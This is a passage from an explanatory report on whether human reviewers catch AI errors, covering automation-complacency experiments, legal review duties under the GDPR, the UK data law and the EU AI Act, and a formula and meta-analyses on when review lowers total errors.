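For the 124 students who had to use the detector, Drzakowski measured "monitoring" as disagreement with its advice. One version of the measure counted all disagreements, including those where the detector was right, so a student who rejected its advice at random would have looked like a careful monitor. The other measured how often the student correctly overruled the detector when it was wrong, which is effectively the detection rate (*h*).

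Students who trusted the detector less before the task did not have a reliably higher detection rate. The relationship was in the expected direction but small (a standardised coefficient of −0.15), and it could easily have arisen by chance. Trust ratings taken after the task had a clear negative relationship with detection (−0.36), but noticing the detector's mistakes could have lowered students' trust in it. Some students also had a much worse detector than others, which could have affected both trust and detection. Drzakowski's abstract calls the effect of trust on monitoring positive, but the tables show a negative one.

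The task may also have made complacency unlikely. Each bag stayed on the screen while the detector scanned it, and students had nothing else to do, so most of them probably formed their own opinion anyway. People in the 1993 experiment likewise had only the engine monitor to watch.

Students' general attitude to machines was even less informative. Drzakowski gave them the complacency-potential questionnaire, which asks, for example, whether people prefer a cash machine to a bank clerk. Students with higher scores trusted the detector more before the task but not after it, and they overruled its mistakes about as often as everyone else. The questionnaire was not very reliable here, which would weaken any relationship. Still, general attitudes seem to have influenced what students expected of an unfamiliar machine, until they began to judge it by what they saw it do.

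### Meeting a failure and hearing about one

In a 2008 study by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, participants supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Both groups received an instruction to cross-check the aid's diagnoses, and one group also saw the aid fail during training. That group opened more of the readings needed to verify a diagnosis, but neither group opened them all.

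Operators who later followed a wrong diagnosis tended to have checked less, so checking had some value. It is less clear that distrust caused the checking. A failure during training can make people more suspicious, but it also shows them what a wrong diagnosis looks like and gives them practice in exposing one. Hearing only that "AI makes mistakes" can make a reviewer suspicious but doesn't provide that practice.

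### Looking without seeing

More checking helps only if people recognise an error when they look at it, and often they do not. In another 2008 experiment with a diagnostic aid, Manzey and colleagues examined what people had opened before they accepted a wrong diagnosis from the aid. About half of them had looked at all the data that contradicted it, so they would have appeared to check properly in any record of clicks.

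Duley and colleagues had found something similar in 1997 with the flight simulation from the earlier complacency experiments. They laid the engine gauges over the display with the drifting marker, so participants could not do one task without looking at the other. The participants still missed the automation's failures. People can look at a display without thinking about it, so eye tracking would have made their monitoring look better than it was.

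This could happen in several ways in a review. The aid's answer may lead the reviewer to read an ambiguous figure as consistent with it. The reviewer may notice a conflict but assume that the aid has probably accounted for it. Or the reviewer may go through the documents as a routine, having already decided. Distrust might protect against the second, because a suspicious reviewer is less likely to make that assumption. It would not help someone who lacks the knowledge to see the conflict.

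Errors are harder to find when they are rare. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search cluttered images for a target. People missed about 7 per cent of the targets when half of the images contained one, and about 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. In both cases they looked at every image, and finding targets was their only task.

Part of this effect may come from haste. Someone who has answered "nothing there" dozens of times can press the key again before noticing the target. In 2007, Fleck and Mitroff found that people missed few rare targets when they could correct their last answer. But in 2009, Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe showed that in more difficult searches, people still often missed rare targets when they could correct themselves. An undo button may therefore help a reviewer who clicks too fast, but it is less likely to help with a subtle error in a long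 file.

As an AI system improves, its reviewers' situation gets closer to the one-in-a-hundred condition. They see many correct decisions for each wrong one, which works against a general warning to be suspicious. The baggage study avoided this problem because its detector was wrong on at least 15 per cent of the bags, so its results probably overstate how well people would do with a system that seldom errs.

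### Distrust and knowing where a system fails

So far, distrust has meant a low opinion of a system as a whole. A reviewer may instead know that the system is good at most cases but bad at a particular kind, and this knowledge greatly affects how many errors the same amount of checking will find.

Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions, 50 of them wrong. A reviewer has time to examine 200 files closely and spots 80 per cent of the errors in them. If the reviewer distrusts all the decisions equally and picks files at random, about 10 of the 200 will contain errors, and the reviewer will find about 8. A more distrustful colleague who examines 400 files will find about 16, in twice the time. Now suppose 40 of the 50 errors are in 200 files with handwritten forms. A reviewer who knows this can examine those files and find 32 errors, four times as many as the first reviewer for the same work.

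Lee and See call what this third reviewer has resolution and functional specificity, neither of which an overall trust rating measures. Resolution is how much a person's trust changes with a system's capability. Someone with poor resolution trusts a system that is right 80 per cent of the time almost as much as one that is right 99 per cent of the time. Functional specificity is how far a person's trust attaches to particular parts of a system, so that they can trust its arithmetic but doubt its reading of handwriting.

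People do not always make these distinctions by themselves. In the dairy, distrust of one function of an automatic component spread to another function of that component, but not to other components. Some of this distrust may have been justified, since a component that performs one function badly may perform another badly too. But operators who distrust something that works will spend time checking it, which leaves them less time for whatever is failing.

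Explaining how an automated aid behaves may reduce complacency. Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) found that complacency was more likely when operators received no such explanation. The railway results partly fit this, since signallers who said they understood the route-setting system intervened less, perhaps because they knew which of its decisions to leave alone. However, Balfe and colleagues asked signallers for their opinion and did not test their knowledge, so the signallers may only have thought they understood the system.

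Learning about a system can also raise or lower a person's trust in it. Jieun Lee cites one driving study in which people who heard about the automation's limits trusted it less at first, and another in which a detailed description led drivers to trust it too much. Neither result shows whether the drivers became better at recognising situations where the system would fail, which is what would matter to a reviewer.

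Knowing a system's weak points can also mislead a reviewer. In the example, the reviewer who concentrates on handwritten forms never opens the other 800 files, which contain 10 errors. If the supplier updates the system so that it reads handwriting well but makes more mistakes with foreign addresses, the reviewer will keep checking the wrong files until somebody measures the errors again. Checking a few of the other files at random would reduce the gain somewhat, but it could help the reviewer notice the change.

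## What do laws and contracts require of a human reviewer?

Most laws and contracts that require human review specify that a person must take part in a decision, when they must do so, and what power they have to change it. Few require anyone to find out where the system tends to fail, although a reviewer who knows this can find several times as many errors in the same working day.

### Where a duty can apply

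Suppose a city uses an AI system to assess applications for housing benefit. A ban on solely automated decisions would stop the city from refusing anyone on the system's output alone. A duty of prior review would require an official to examine each proposed refusal before it took effect. A duty of review on appeal would let the system refuse people by itself, as long as an official reconsidered the case when an applicant objected. A design duty would fall mainly on the company that built the system, which would have to ensure that officials could understand, override and stop it.

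One law often combines several of these. Bans usually have exceptions, and an organisation that uses an exception typically has to offer an appeal. An organisation can also avoid a ban by having an official review every decision, so a ban often leads to prior review even though the law doesn't strictly require it.

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, bills, guidance documents, court rulings and manuals, and sorted them by the kind of human input they call for. Twenty of them, all laws or bills, restrict "solely" automated decisions, and many of these follow the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Argentina, Kenya, Mauritius and South Africa prohibit such decisions by default, while Brazil and Uganda allow them but protect the people affected. Green found that twelve of the twenty expressly let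 a person ask for human intervention after the decision.

Another fourteen documents stress that officials keep their discretion. Canada's directive on automated decisions goes furthest by requiring a human to make the final decision in high-impact federal cases. Most of the others concern American tools that estimate, for example, how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. In *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider such a score in sentencing on the understanding that they would use their own discretion. But a judge can have discretion and still adopt every score without reading the file.

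The remaining seven require human input to be "meaningful", as in a Washington State law on government use of facial recognition. Green found that none defined the word precisely, but that they suggested the reviewer should be able to overrule the algorithm, should understand how it works, and should weigh all the relevant information without depending on its recommendation. Being able to overrule the algorithm lets a reviewer correct an error they have already found, but finding one depends more on understanding the system and looking at the evidence.

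The totals don't reliably show how common each approach is. Green found the documents by searching for recent legislation and following up academic and news coverage, and deliberately included papers about two controversial groups of risk-assessment tools. Those papers make up ten of the fourteen documents on discretion. The survey also predates the final version of the EU's AI Act and the UK's latest reform.

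### The GDPR and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organisation may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorises it. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

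Green points out that, if "solely" is read literally, any nominal human involvement takes a decision outside the article, so an organisation has an incentive to appoint someone to approve whatever the computer proposes. To prevent this, the Article 29 Working Party, the joint body of European data protection authorities, issued guidance that oversight must be more than "a token gesture" and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision.

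In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with another way around Article 22 of the GDPR. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a bank a poor score for a loan applicant, and the bank had refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and the bank made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter a contract. Otherwise, the applicant could struggle to get an explanation, since the agency would claim to have decided nothing and the bank would not know how the agency had calculated the score.

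Under the ruling, a score's influence on the decision matters more than whether a clerk handles the application. The German court that referred the case had found that an insufficient score led to refusal in almost all consumer loan applications. This is evidence of the score's influence, but it does not by itself prove that the clerks failed to check. If a score is right 98 per cent of the time, a reviewer who catches every error will agree with it 98 per cent of the time, and one who never opens a file will agree with it every time. A high rate of agreement is therefore weak evidence of how carefully anyone checked, and records of the evidence each reviewer examined would be more informative.

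The European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025 as part of a package of changes to digital law. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the amendments were still under negotiation in the summer of 2026.

### Britain's choice between review and appeal

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR's rule after leaving the EU but has since rewritten it. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. The new text states that a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, a test regulators had already read into the old text.

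The reform also made more of these decisions lawful. Organisations may now generally let a system make significant decisions by itself if they tell the people affected about the decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. A solely automated decision that uses especially sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnic origin, still needs either the person's explicit consent or a basis in contract or law that also serves a substantial public interest.

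In most cases, therefore, British organisations can choose whether human review comes before or after a decision. A lender can have someone properly consider each application before deciding, and these rules then give the applicant no right to a further human review. Or it can automate the decision and provide a review to anyone who asks. If a lender claims that someone considered an application but nobody did so properly, the applicant may never learn that the right to a later review applies, so a great deal depends on what counts as meaningful human involvement.

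The Act lets the police withhold the usual safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, but they must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. This reconsideration doesn't depend on the affected person knowing about the decision or objecting to it, so it could catch errors that an ordinary appeal would miss.

The test for the intelligence services is much weaker. A decision counts as entirely automated only if the process gives no human being an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. The rules would apparently not apply if an official had that opportunity but never used it.

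### What the British regulator counts as meaningful

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, sets out what it expects of a reviewer in *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), part of its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM). The reviewer should examine the decision while the review can still affect the outcome, consider the data and factors behind it, and have the discretion and authority to change it. They should also have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks.

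Designing the system, or entering data before it decides, does not count as reviewing its decision. In the ICO's example, a clocking-in system flags an employee for repeated lateness. If a human resources manager reviews the attendance data and then decides to issue a warning, the manager's involvement is meaningful.

Another ICO document, *Meaningful human involvement*, which is part of a report on recruitment, describes an employer whose software rates job candidates red, amber or green. The manager has been trained to review every score and can open each candidate's answers, but concentrates on the greens and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated even though the manager clicked the button. The same manager may still make a properly human decision about a green candidate. Most of the employers the ICO spoke to had thought their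 tools only supported human decisions.

The example distinguishes having a reviewer present from having one who actually checks more clearly than most laws do. It also shows that inattention may do the most harm to people the software wrongly marks red. Probably nobody will discover those mistakes, whereas the manager may discover that someone was wrongly marked green when reading that person's answers.

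The ICO applies its criteria to every decision and does not accept occasional spot checks, because some people's cases would then go unreviewed. This can conflict with finding as many errors as possible. Suppose a benefits office has enough staff to examine 200 of its 1,000 monthly decisions closely. If the staff spend the same hours on all 1,000, each file gets a fifth of the attention, and they may find fewer errors than if they had studied the 200 riskiest. The ICO's aim is to protect each person's claim to individual consideration, not to minimise total error. But the office could still treat all 1,000 decisions as automated, offer appeals, and examine the 200 riskiest files as an extra precaution.

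The ICO calls review after a decision "human intervention", to distinguish it from involvement in making the decision. In *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), it recommends giving the reviewer all the relevant data the system used and requiring the reviewer to consider any new evidence from the person affected. The organisation normally has one month to respond to a request, and can extend this by two months if the request is complex or the person has made several. This deadline doesn't guarantee the reviewer a set amount of time with the file.

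The ICO consulted on a draft of this guidance until 29 May 2026, with a final version due that summer, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*. But in November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed its products on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. The ICO must also write a statutory code of practice, which Mondaq does not expect to take effect until 2027. Courts will have to take the code into account in relevant cases, which will give it more force than ordinary guidance. With Parliament's approval, ministers can also make regulations under the Act that define whether particular kinds of human involvement count as meaningful.

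### The EU AI Act divides the work

The EU's AI Act regulates systems as well as decisions. It splits responsibility for human oversight between the provider, which develops the system or has it developed, and the deployer, which uses it. If a hospital buys diagnostic software, for example, the software company is usually the provider and the hospital is the deployer. The oversight rules apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in recruitment, education, migration and access to essential services.

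Article 14 of the EU AI Act, as consolidated on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. Providers can build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to put in place, or do both. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate", so a simple document-sorting tool may need less oversight than a system that controls machinery.

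Article 26, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 26*, requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and keep the automatic logs they control for a suitable period, normally at least six months. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a serious enough risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities.

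The provider knows how the system behaves in tests, but the hospital decides how many cases each doctor gets and may not know which kinds of image the software misreads unless the provider tells it. Article 26 expressly preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources when carrying out the provider's oversight measures. A regulator could argue that a reviewer with an impossible caseload lacks the "necessary support", but the Act sets no caseload limit.

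Article 14 also names automation bias, which is unusual in a statute. It describes the bias as a possible tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on a system's output, and requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of it. A warning in the manual might partly meet this requirement, but awareness alone is unlikely to be enough. The trial in Pakistan suggested that wrong advice can mislead even doctors with AI training.

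The requirement that overseers understand a system's limitations looks more useful, because knowing them could help a radiologist decide which images to examine most closely. But providers will have to describe the limitations precisely, since a warning that "the system may make mistakes" doesn't help anyone choose what to check.

Under most of Article 14, a person can oversee a system by watching its operation and stepping in when necessary, without having to review every output. This is closer to the job of the Royal Majesty's officers than to that of a clerk approving applications. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as using cameras to match faces in a crowd against a database. There, the deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

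"Separately" suggests that the second person should do more than countersign, but the article doesn't specify whether that person may see the first one's conclusion beforehand. EU or national law can also exempt law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum authorities where it considers the requirement disproportionate, although a wrong match in these areas can lead to someone's arrest or detention. When police use a system to identify people from recordings after the event, Article 26 still bars them from making a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the system's output.

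None of these duties yet applies to high-risk systems. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Cuatrecasas's *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and education. For systems built into products already covered by EU safety law, the date is 2 August 2028. Meanwhile, Article 22 of the GDPR still applies to decisions about individuals.

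### American states and two Asian laws

Under the version of Colorado's AI Act that the legislature passed in 2024, a company that used a high-risk system to make an adverse decision about someone's job, loan or housing would have to offer an appeal, with human review if technically feasible. A company could argue that human review was not feasible, and the requirement would apply only to decisions that people contested.

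California's privacy regulator adopted rules in 2025 on technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making. Businesses that already use it for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. Much like the British definition, California's excludes businesses where a person is sufficiently involved in the decision. That person must know how to interpret the technology's output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision. A business that uses such technology must generally let people opt out, but in some cases it can offer an appeal to a qualified human reviewer instead.

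Health insurance rules are stricter about who decides. Under a California law in force since January 2025, an insurer may not let an AI tool deny or delay care on the ground that it is medically unnecessary. A doctor or other licensed professional competent in the clinical issue must decide, after considering the patient's history and circumstances and the requesting clinician's recommendation. A 2025 Arizona law requires an insurer's medical director to review such denials individually and exercise independent medical judgement.

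These insurance laws specify both the reviewer's expertise and the evidence to consider, so they come closer than most to describing an actual check. They cover only denials, which makes sense if the aim is to protect patients from losing care. But the reviews therefore miss treatments the tool wrongly approves, so an insurer can't use them alone to estimate the tool's overall error rate.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires businesses that provide high-impact AI to have people manage and supervise it. Vietnam's AI law, passed in December 2025, provides for human oversight of high-risk systems. Both laws are closer to the EU's AI Act than to a right of appeal because they focus on how businesses design and run a system.

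### Duties in contracts

Contracts can create a review duty where no law does. Under Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025, customers who use its models to advise consumers in fields such as law, healthcare and insurance must have a qualified professional review the output before it becomes final. OpenAI's policy of October 2025 forbids customers from automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas, including employment, credit and housing, without human review. It also requires them to involve a licensed professional in tailored advice that needs a licence, such as medical advice.

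The two companies can withdraw access from customers who break these terms, but they rarely see what happens to an answer after it leaves their systems. If someone at a law firm sends a software-generated letter without reading it, the model's developer has no obvious way to find out. The client who receives the letter is usually not a party to the developer's contract, so may have no right to enforce the promised review.

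Public bodies can put more specific terms into procurement contracts. In 2025, an EU-supported group of procurement specialists published model clauses for buying AI, including a version for high-risk systems that follows the AI Act. A city that adopts them can require its supplier to design a system for effective human oversight before Article 14 applies in December 2027. The clauses are voluntary, and even if a supplier agrees to them, the city still has to provide competent staff who have enough time.

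### How the duties compare

The table compares what several of these duties require. It marks recommendations from draft guidance, because they don't have the same force as legal requirements.

| Duty | Reviewer's competence | Time for each case | Authority | Information | Measurement of errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Not in the article; regulators' guidance calls for it | None set | Not in the article; regulators' guidance calls for power to change the decision | Regulators' guidance calls for all relevant data | None required |
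| UK rules, with the ICO's draft guidance | Draft guidance: suitable training and qualifications | None set | Draft guidance: discretion and authority to alter the decision | Draft guidance: the relevant data and factors | Draft guidance: monitor the outcomes of reviews that people request |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Necessary competence and training | None set, though deployers must give "necessary support" | Power to disregard, override or reverse output | The system's capacities and limitations, and help with interpreting its output | Deployers must monitor the system, but need not measure errors caught |
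| California rules on automated decisions | Must know how to interpret and use the output | None set | Power to make or change the decision | The output and other relevant information | None required of the reviewer |
| California health insurance law | Licensed and competent in the clinical issue | No minimum | The professional makes the decision | Clinical history, circumstances and the requesting clinician's recommendation | Insurers must periodically review the tool's performance, but need not measure errors caught |
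| Anthropic's usage policy (2025) | Qualified professional in the field | None set | Review before the output becomes final | None specified | None required |

None of these duties sets a minimum time per case or a maximum caseload. A recruiter with two eight-hour days to consider 400 applications has 2.4 minutes for each, including time to record the decision. That might be enough to confirm that an applicant holds a driving licence but not to assess a long interview transcript, so a single legal minimum for every task would make little sense. An organisation could still estimate how long a proper check takes and employ enough reviewers to do it. The ICO's criteria imply something similar, since a reviewer cannot take the relevant data into account without time to read it.

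The ICO comes closest to recommending that someone measure the results of review. It advises organisations to monitor what happens when people ask for human intervention, because frequent changes to decisions may indicate a problem with the automated system. Suppose a system refuses 1,000 applications, 100 of them wrongly. Fifty of the refused applicants ask for a review, including 30 who were wrongly refused. The reviewers overturn 20 refusals, 18 of which were wrong.

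The organisation would see that reviewers had changed 40 per cent of the contested decisions, which ought to prompt an investigation. It would not see that they had upheld 12 wrong refusals and overturned two correct ones, or that another 70 wrongly refused applicants had never asked for a review. Reviewers detected only 18 per cent of all wrong refusals. To find this out, the organisation would have to establish the right answer for a sample of all 1,000 cases, including uncontested ones, and none of the duties in the table requires this.

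## When does adding a reviewer lower the total number of errors?

Adding a reviewer lowers the total number of errors only if the reviewer corrects more wrong decisions than they introduce. This depends on the AI as well as the reviewer, so a person who improves the results of one system can worsen the results of a more accurate one. Organisations seldom have to find out whether human review reduces errors.

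### The condition for improvement

The condition follows from the AI error rate (*e*), the detection rate (*h*) and the false correction rate (*f*). The AI errors that the reviewer leaves in place make up *e*(1 − *h*) of all decisions, and the errors that the reviewer introduces make up (1 − *e*)*f*. The error rate after review is therefore

*e*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

This is lower than *e* when

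*e*·*h* > (1 − *e*)·*f*

The left side is the share of all decisions that the reviewer corrects, and the right side is the share that the reviewer changes from correct to incorrect.

Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 decisions, and its reviewer corrects 40 per cent of the errors and wrongly changes 1 per cent of the right decisions. If the system is wrong 5 per cent of the time, it makes 50 errors. The reviewer corrects 20 of them but wrongly changes 9.5 of the 950 right decisions, so the total falls from 50 to 39.5. If a better system is wrong only 1 per cent of the time, the same reviewer corrects 4 of its 10 errors but wrongly changes 9.9 of its 990 right decisions, so the total rises from 10 to 15.9.

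With these values of *h* and *f*, review removes as many errors as it adds when the AI is wrong about 2.4 per cent of the time. To lower the total number of errors with the better system, the reviewer would have to catch more than 99 per cent of its errors or wrongly change no more than about 4 in every 1,000 correct decisions.

A reviewer is less likely to lower the total number of errors when the AI is more accurate, because there are fewer errors to correct and more correct decisions to wrongly change. Reviewers may also catch a smaller share of the errors, since people tend to miss rare ones. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on controlling AI output where mistakes have serious consequences, cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon in which the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as the AI becomes more accurate.

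But reviewers may also overrule a better system less often, which would lower *f*. A reviewer who approves everything has an *h* and an *f* of zero and leaves the error rate unchanged. So better AI does not guarantee that review will do harm, but to remain useful, a reviewer has to become much more selective about what to change.

The number of errors also depends on the number of decisions. In an example from *Flow-by-Flow*, AI triples the applications a review agency receives, while better screening halves the agency's error rate. As a result, the agency wrongly approves 50% more applications than before.

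### When some errors do more harm than others

The condition so far counts every error equally. If correcting an AI error prevents an average harm of *C*, and each new error does an average harm of *D*, review reduces total harm when

*e*·*h*·*C* > (1 − *e*)·*f*·*D*

With the better system, the reviewer corrected 4 errors and introduced 9.9. The review would still be worthwhile if each corrected error would have done more than about 2.5 times as much harm as each new one. This could easily be true of software that checks X-rays for fractures. If the software misses a fracture, a patient may go home with a broken bone, whereas a reviewer who wrongly suspects one may only cause an unnecessary second scan.

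Review can also reduce the number of errors but increase the total harm, if the errors it introduces are worse than the ones it corrects. With the weaker system, the reviewer corrected 20 errors and introduced 9.5. Suppose the system approves benefit payments, the corrections stop small overpayments, and the new errors cut off families who were entitled to the money. Review would then do more harm than good if losing a payment were more than about 2.1 times as bad as an overpayment. The reviewer's wages are a further cost in both cases.

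### What the studies compare

Researchers who study people working with AI often compare the AI alone with the AI plus a reviewer, which shows whether review improves on full automation. The formula makes the same comparison. Other studies compare people working alone with similar people using AI, which can help a hospital decide whether to buy a diagnostic tool. Neither comparison isolates the effect of requiring review, because some organisations would review decisions anyway. To measure that effect, researchers need to compare voluntary review with compulsory review.

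Requiring human review can raise the total number of errors even when insurers that already review their decisions make fewer errors than those that don't. Suppose ten insurers use the same system, which is wrong 5 per cent of the time. Six choose to review its decisions, and their reviewers correct 40 per cent of the errors but make 1 per cent of the right decisions wrong. These six make 39.5 errors per 1,000 decisions, while the other four make 50. If the four comply with a new review requirement by hiring hurried reviewers who correct only 10 per cent of the errors and still make 1 per cent of the right decisions wrong, their errors rise to 54.5 per 1,000. The requirement changes nothing at the other six, so total errors rise.

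In a fair test, researchers would make review compulsory in some randomly chosen offices and leave it optional in the others. They would then check both groups' decisions against the correct answers, including decisions that nobody reviewed.

Even without a duty to review, whether a reviewer appears to reduce errors can depend on what the same set of decisions is compared with. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) analysed seven clinical studies in which doctors gave a diagnosis, saw an AI system's answer and then made a final decision. The percentages in the table are calculated from their published counts.

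| Diagnosis | Doctors alone: wrong | AI alone: wrong | AI errors corrected (*h*) | Right AI answers rejected (*f*) | Final decisions: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee lesions (MRI) | 23.7% | 19.8% | 66% | 20% | 22.7% |
| Heartbeat patterns (ECG) | 40.7% | 30.0% | 29% | 17% | 33.6% |
| Spinal fractures (X-ray) | 21.2% | 22.2% | 86% | 11% | 11.8% |
| Gastrointestinal bleeding | 27.0% | 16.5% | 49% | 16% | 22.1% |
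| Small-bowel inflammation | 22.3% | 19.2% | 39% | 10% | 19.7% |
| Ulcerative colitis | 17.4% | 20.0% | 63% | 10% | 15.8% |
| Colorectal lesions | 23.1% | 27.1% | 42% | 5% | 19.8% |

In all seven studies, the doctors made fewer errors after seeing the AI's answer than they had alone. But their final decisions contained fewer errors than the AI's own answers in only three of the studies. The radiologists who used the knee system, for example, were more accurate with it than without it, but less accurate than the system alone.

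The knee study also shows why a detection rate alone can mislead. Its radiologists corrected 66 per cent of the AI's errors, while the doctors who looked at colorectal lesions corrected 42 per cent. But the radiologists also rejected 20 per cent of the AI's right answers, so total errors rose from 306 to 352. The other doctors rejected about 5 per cent, and total errors fell from 2,865 to 2,090.

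In all four studies where review raised the number of errors, the AI was more accurate than the doctors, and the doctors seem to have deferred to it too little. In each study, more than 90 per cent of the new errors came from doctors who had made a wrong diagnosis, saw the right answer from the AI and kept their own. This differs from the "dominance trap" described by Campagner and colleagues, in which an AI system that is more accurate than its users discourages them from correcting it.

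Five of the seven studies used a simulated AI system, and every system was wrong on at least 16 per cent of cases. When an AI is wrong a fifth of the time, reviewers lower the total number of errors if their detection rate is more than four times their false correction rate. With a more accurate system, that ratio would have to be higher. The doctors also formed an opinion before they saw the AI's answer. Officials who start from a computer's recommendation may rely less on their own first impression, but they may also catch fewer mistakes.

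### Letting people adjust a prediction

In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) ran an experiment comparing automated predictions with predictions that people could adjust. The 292 participants, most of them students at a technical university in Zurich, predicted how well American high-school students had done in a maths test. Each participant saw 20 short student profiles, with details such as favourite subject and family background, and could earn more money by being accurate.

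Before each set of five profiles, participants chose whether they wanted estimates from a statistical model or from another person. They knew that estimates from both sources were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. The researchers had selected the estimates so that the two sources gave nearly identical figures for each profile. Of the participants, 108 had to accept the estimate they received. The other 184 received a form with the estimate already filled in, and could change it or submit it as it was.

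People who could not adjust the model's estimates chose the model 66 per cent of the time. Letting people adjust the estimates raised that share by 7 percentage points and made them more confident in their predictions, but it also made the predictions slightly less accurate. The average error was 18.0 percentiles with adjustment and 17.4 without it.

The participants changed 63 per cent of the estimates, so they were not simply approving what they saw, but they did not concentrate on the worst ones. They adjusted 60 per cent of the estimates that were at least 26 percentiles from the truth, and 64 per cent of the others. When they made adjustments, they moved the worst estimates by an average of 9.6 percentiles and the others by 11.3.

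Part of the explanation may be that participants saw the same nine facts about each student that the model used. When the model made a very large error, the student had probably done much better or worse than those facts suggested, and participants could not have seen this on the screen. They also received no feedback on their accuracy. Sele and Chugunova acknowledge that experts might make better adjustments, but note that experts tend to rely less on advice, which could make their predictions worse.

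The loss of accuracy was small. People were at least as likely to adjust another person's estimate as the model's, so the experiment is as much evidence about second-guessing in general as about second-guessing AI. It also tested the effect of letting people overrule a system, rather than requiring them to review it.

The increase in uptake could matter more than the loss of accuracy. Suppose officials working alone get 10 per cent of decisions wrong, an AI system gets 5 per cent wrong, and the system with a reviewer gets 6 per cent wrong. Review makes the system worse, but if officials will only use it when they can overrule it, allowing review cuts the error rate from 10 per cent to 6. The experiment cannot show how often this happens, because participants had to choose between two sources of advice and could not decline both. *Putting a Human in the Loop*, the researchers' Oxford Law Blogs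 summary of the study, suggests that the balance between uptake and accuracy depends on the system's reliability, the reviewer's expertise, and whether the reviewer can understand the information the system used.

### What the pooled results say

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, each of which measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone and the two did together. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, which resembles approving a recommendation.

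Hedges' *g* expresses the gap between two average scores in standard deviations, which allows comparison across different tasks. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were more accurate than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate (*g* = −0.54).

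In one set of experiments in the analysis, people used the same interface to identify fake hotel reviews and to classify pictures of birds. The AI was wrong 27 per cent of the time in both tasks. On the hotel reviews, people were wrong about 45 per cent of the time alone and 31 per cent with the AI, which was slightly worse than the AI alone. On the birds, people were wrong 19 per cent of the time alone and only 10 per cent with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves over the AI. These results fit that idea but do not test it directly.

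Later work gives two reasons not to treat −0.23 as a fixed property of working with AI. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on how people oversee AI, notes that the same meta-analysis found no overall gain or loss in the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone. Individual results also varied greatly, so the average is a poor guide to how any particular reviewer will perform.

In October 2026, the same team returned to the question in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), using generative AI agents to find and read the studies. The agents extracted 1,955 results from 420 papers, hardly any of which had appeared in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). In the 171 results that also included the AI's performance alone, the combination again did worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35).

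The agreement between the analyses is reassuring, but the second has its own weaknesses. The agents may have missed studies or misread their designs, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The average also mixes accuracy with measures such as speed and creative quality, and some tasks involved producing something new rather than reviewing a decision. An organisation therefore cannot use the *g* of −0.35 to work out how many errors a reviewer would add.

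Both analyses give reason to doubt that a person and a good AI system will naturally make up for each other's mistakes. But neither compares voluntary with compulsory review. Both also find an average gain over people working alone, which is irrelevant to an organisation that would otherwise fully automate the decision.

### What happens when the AI is confident

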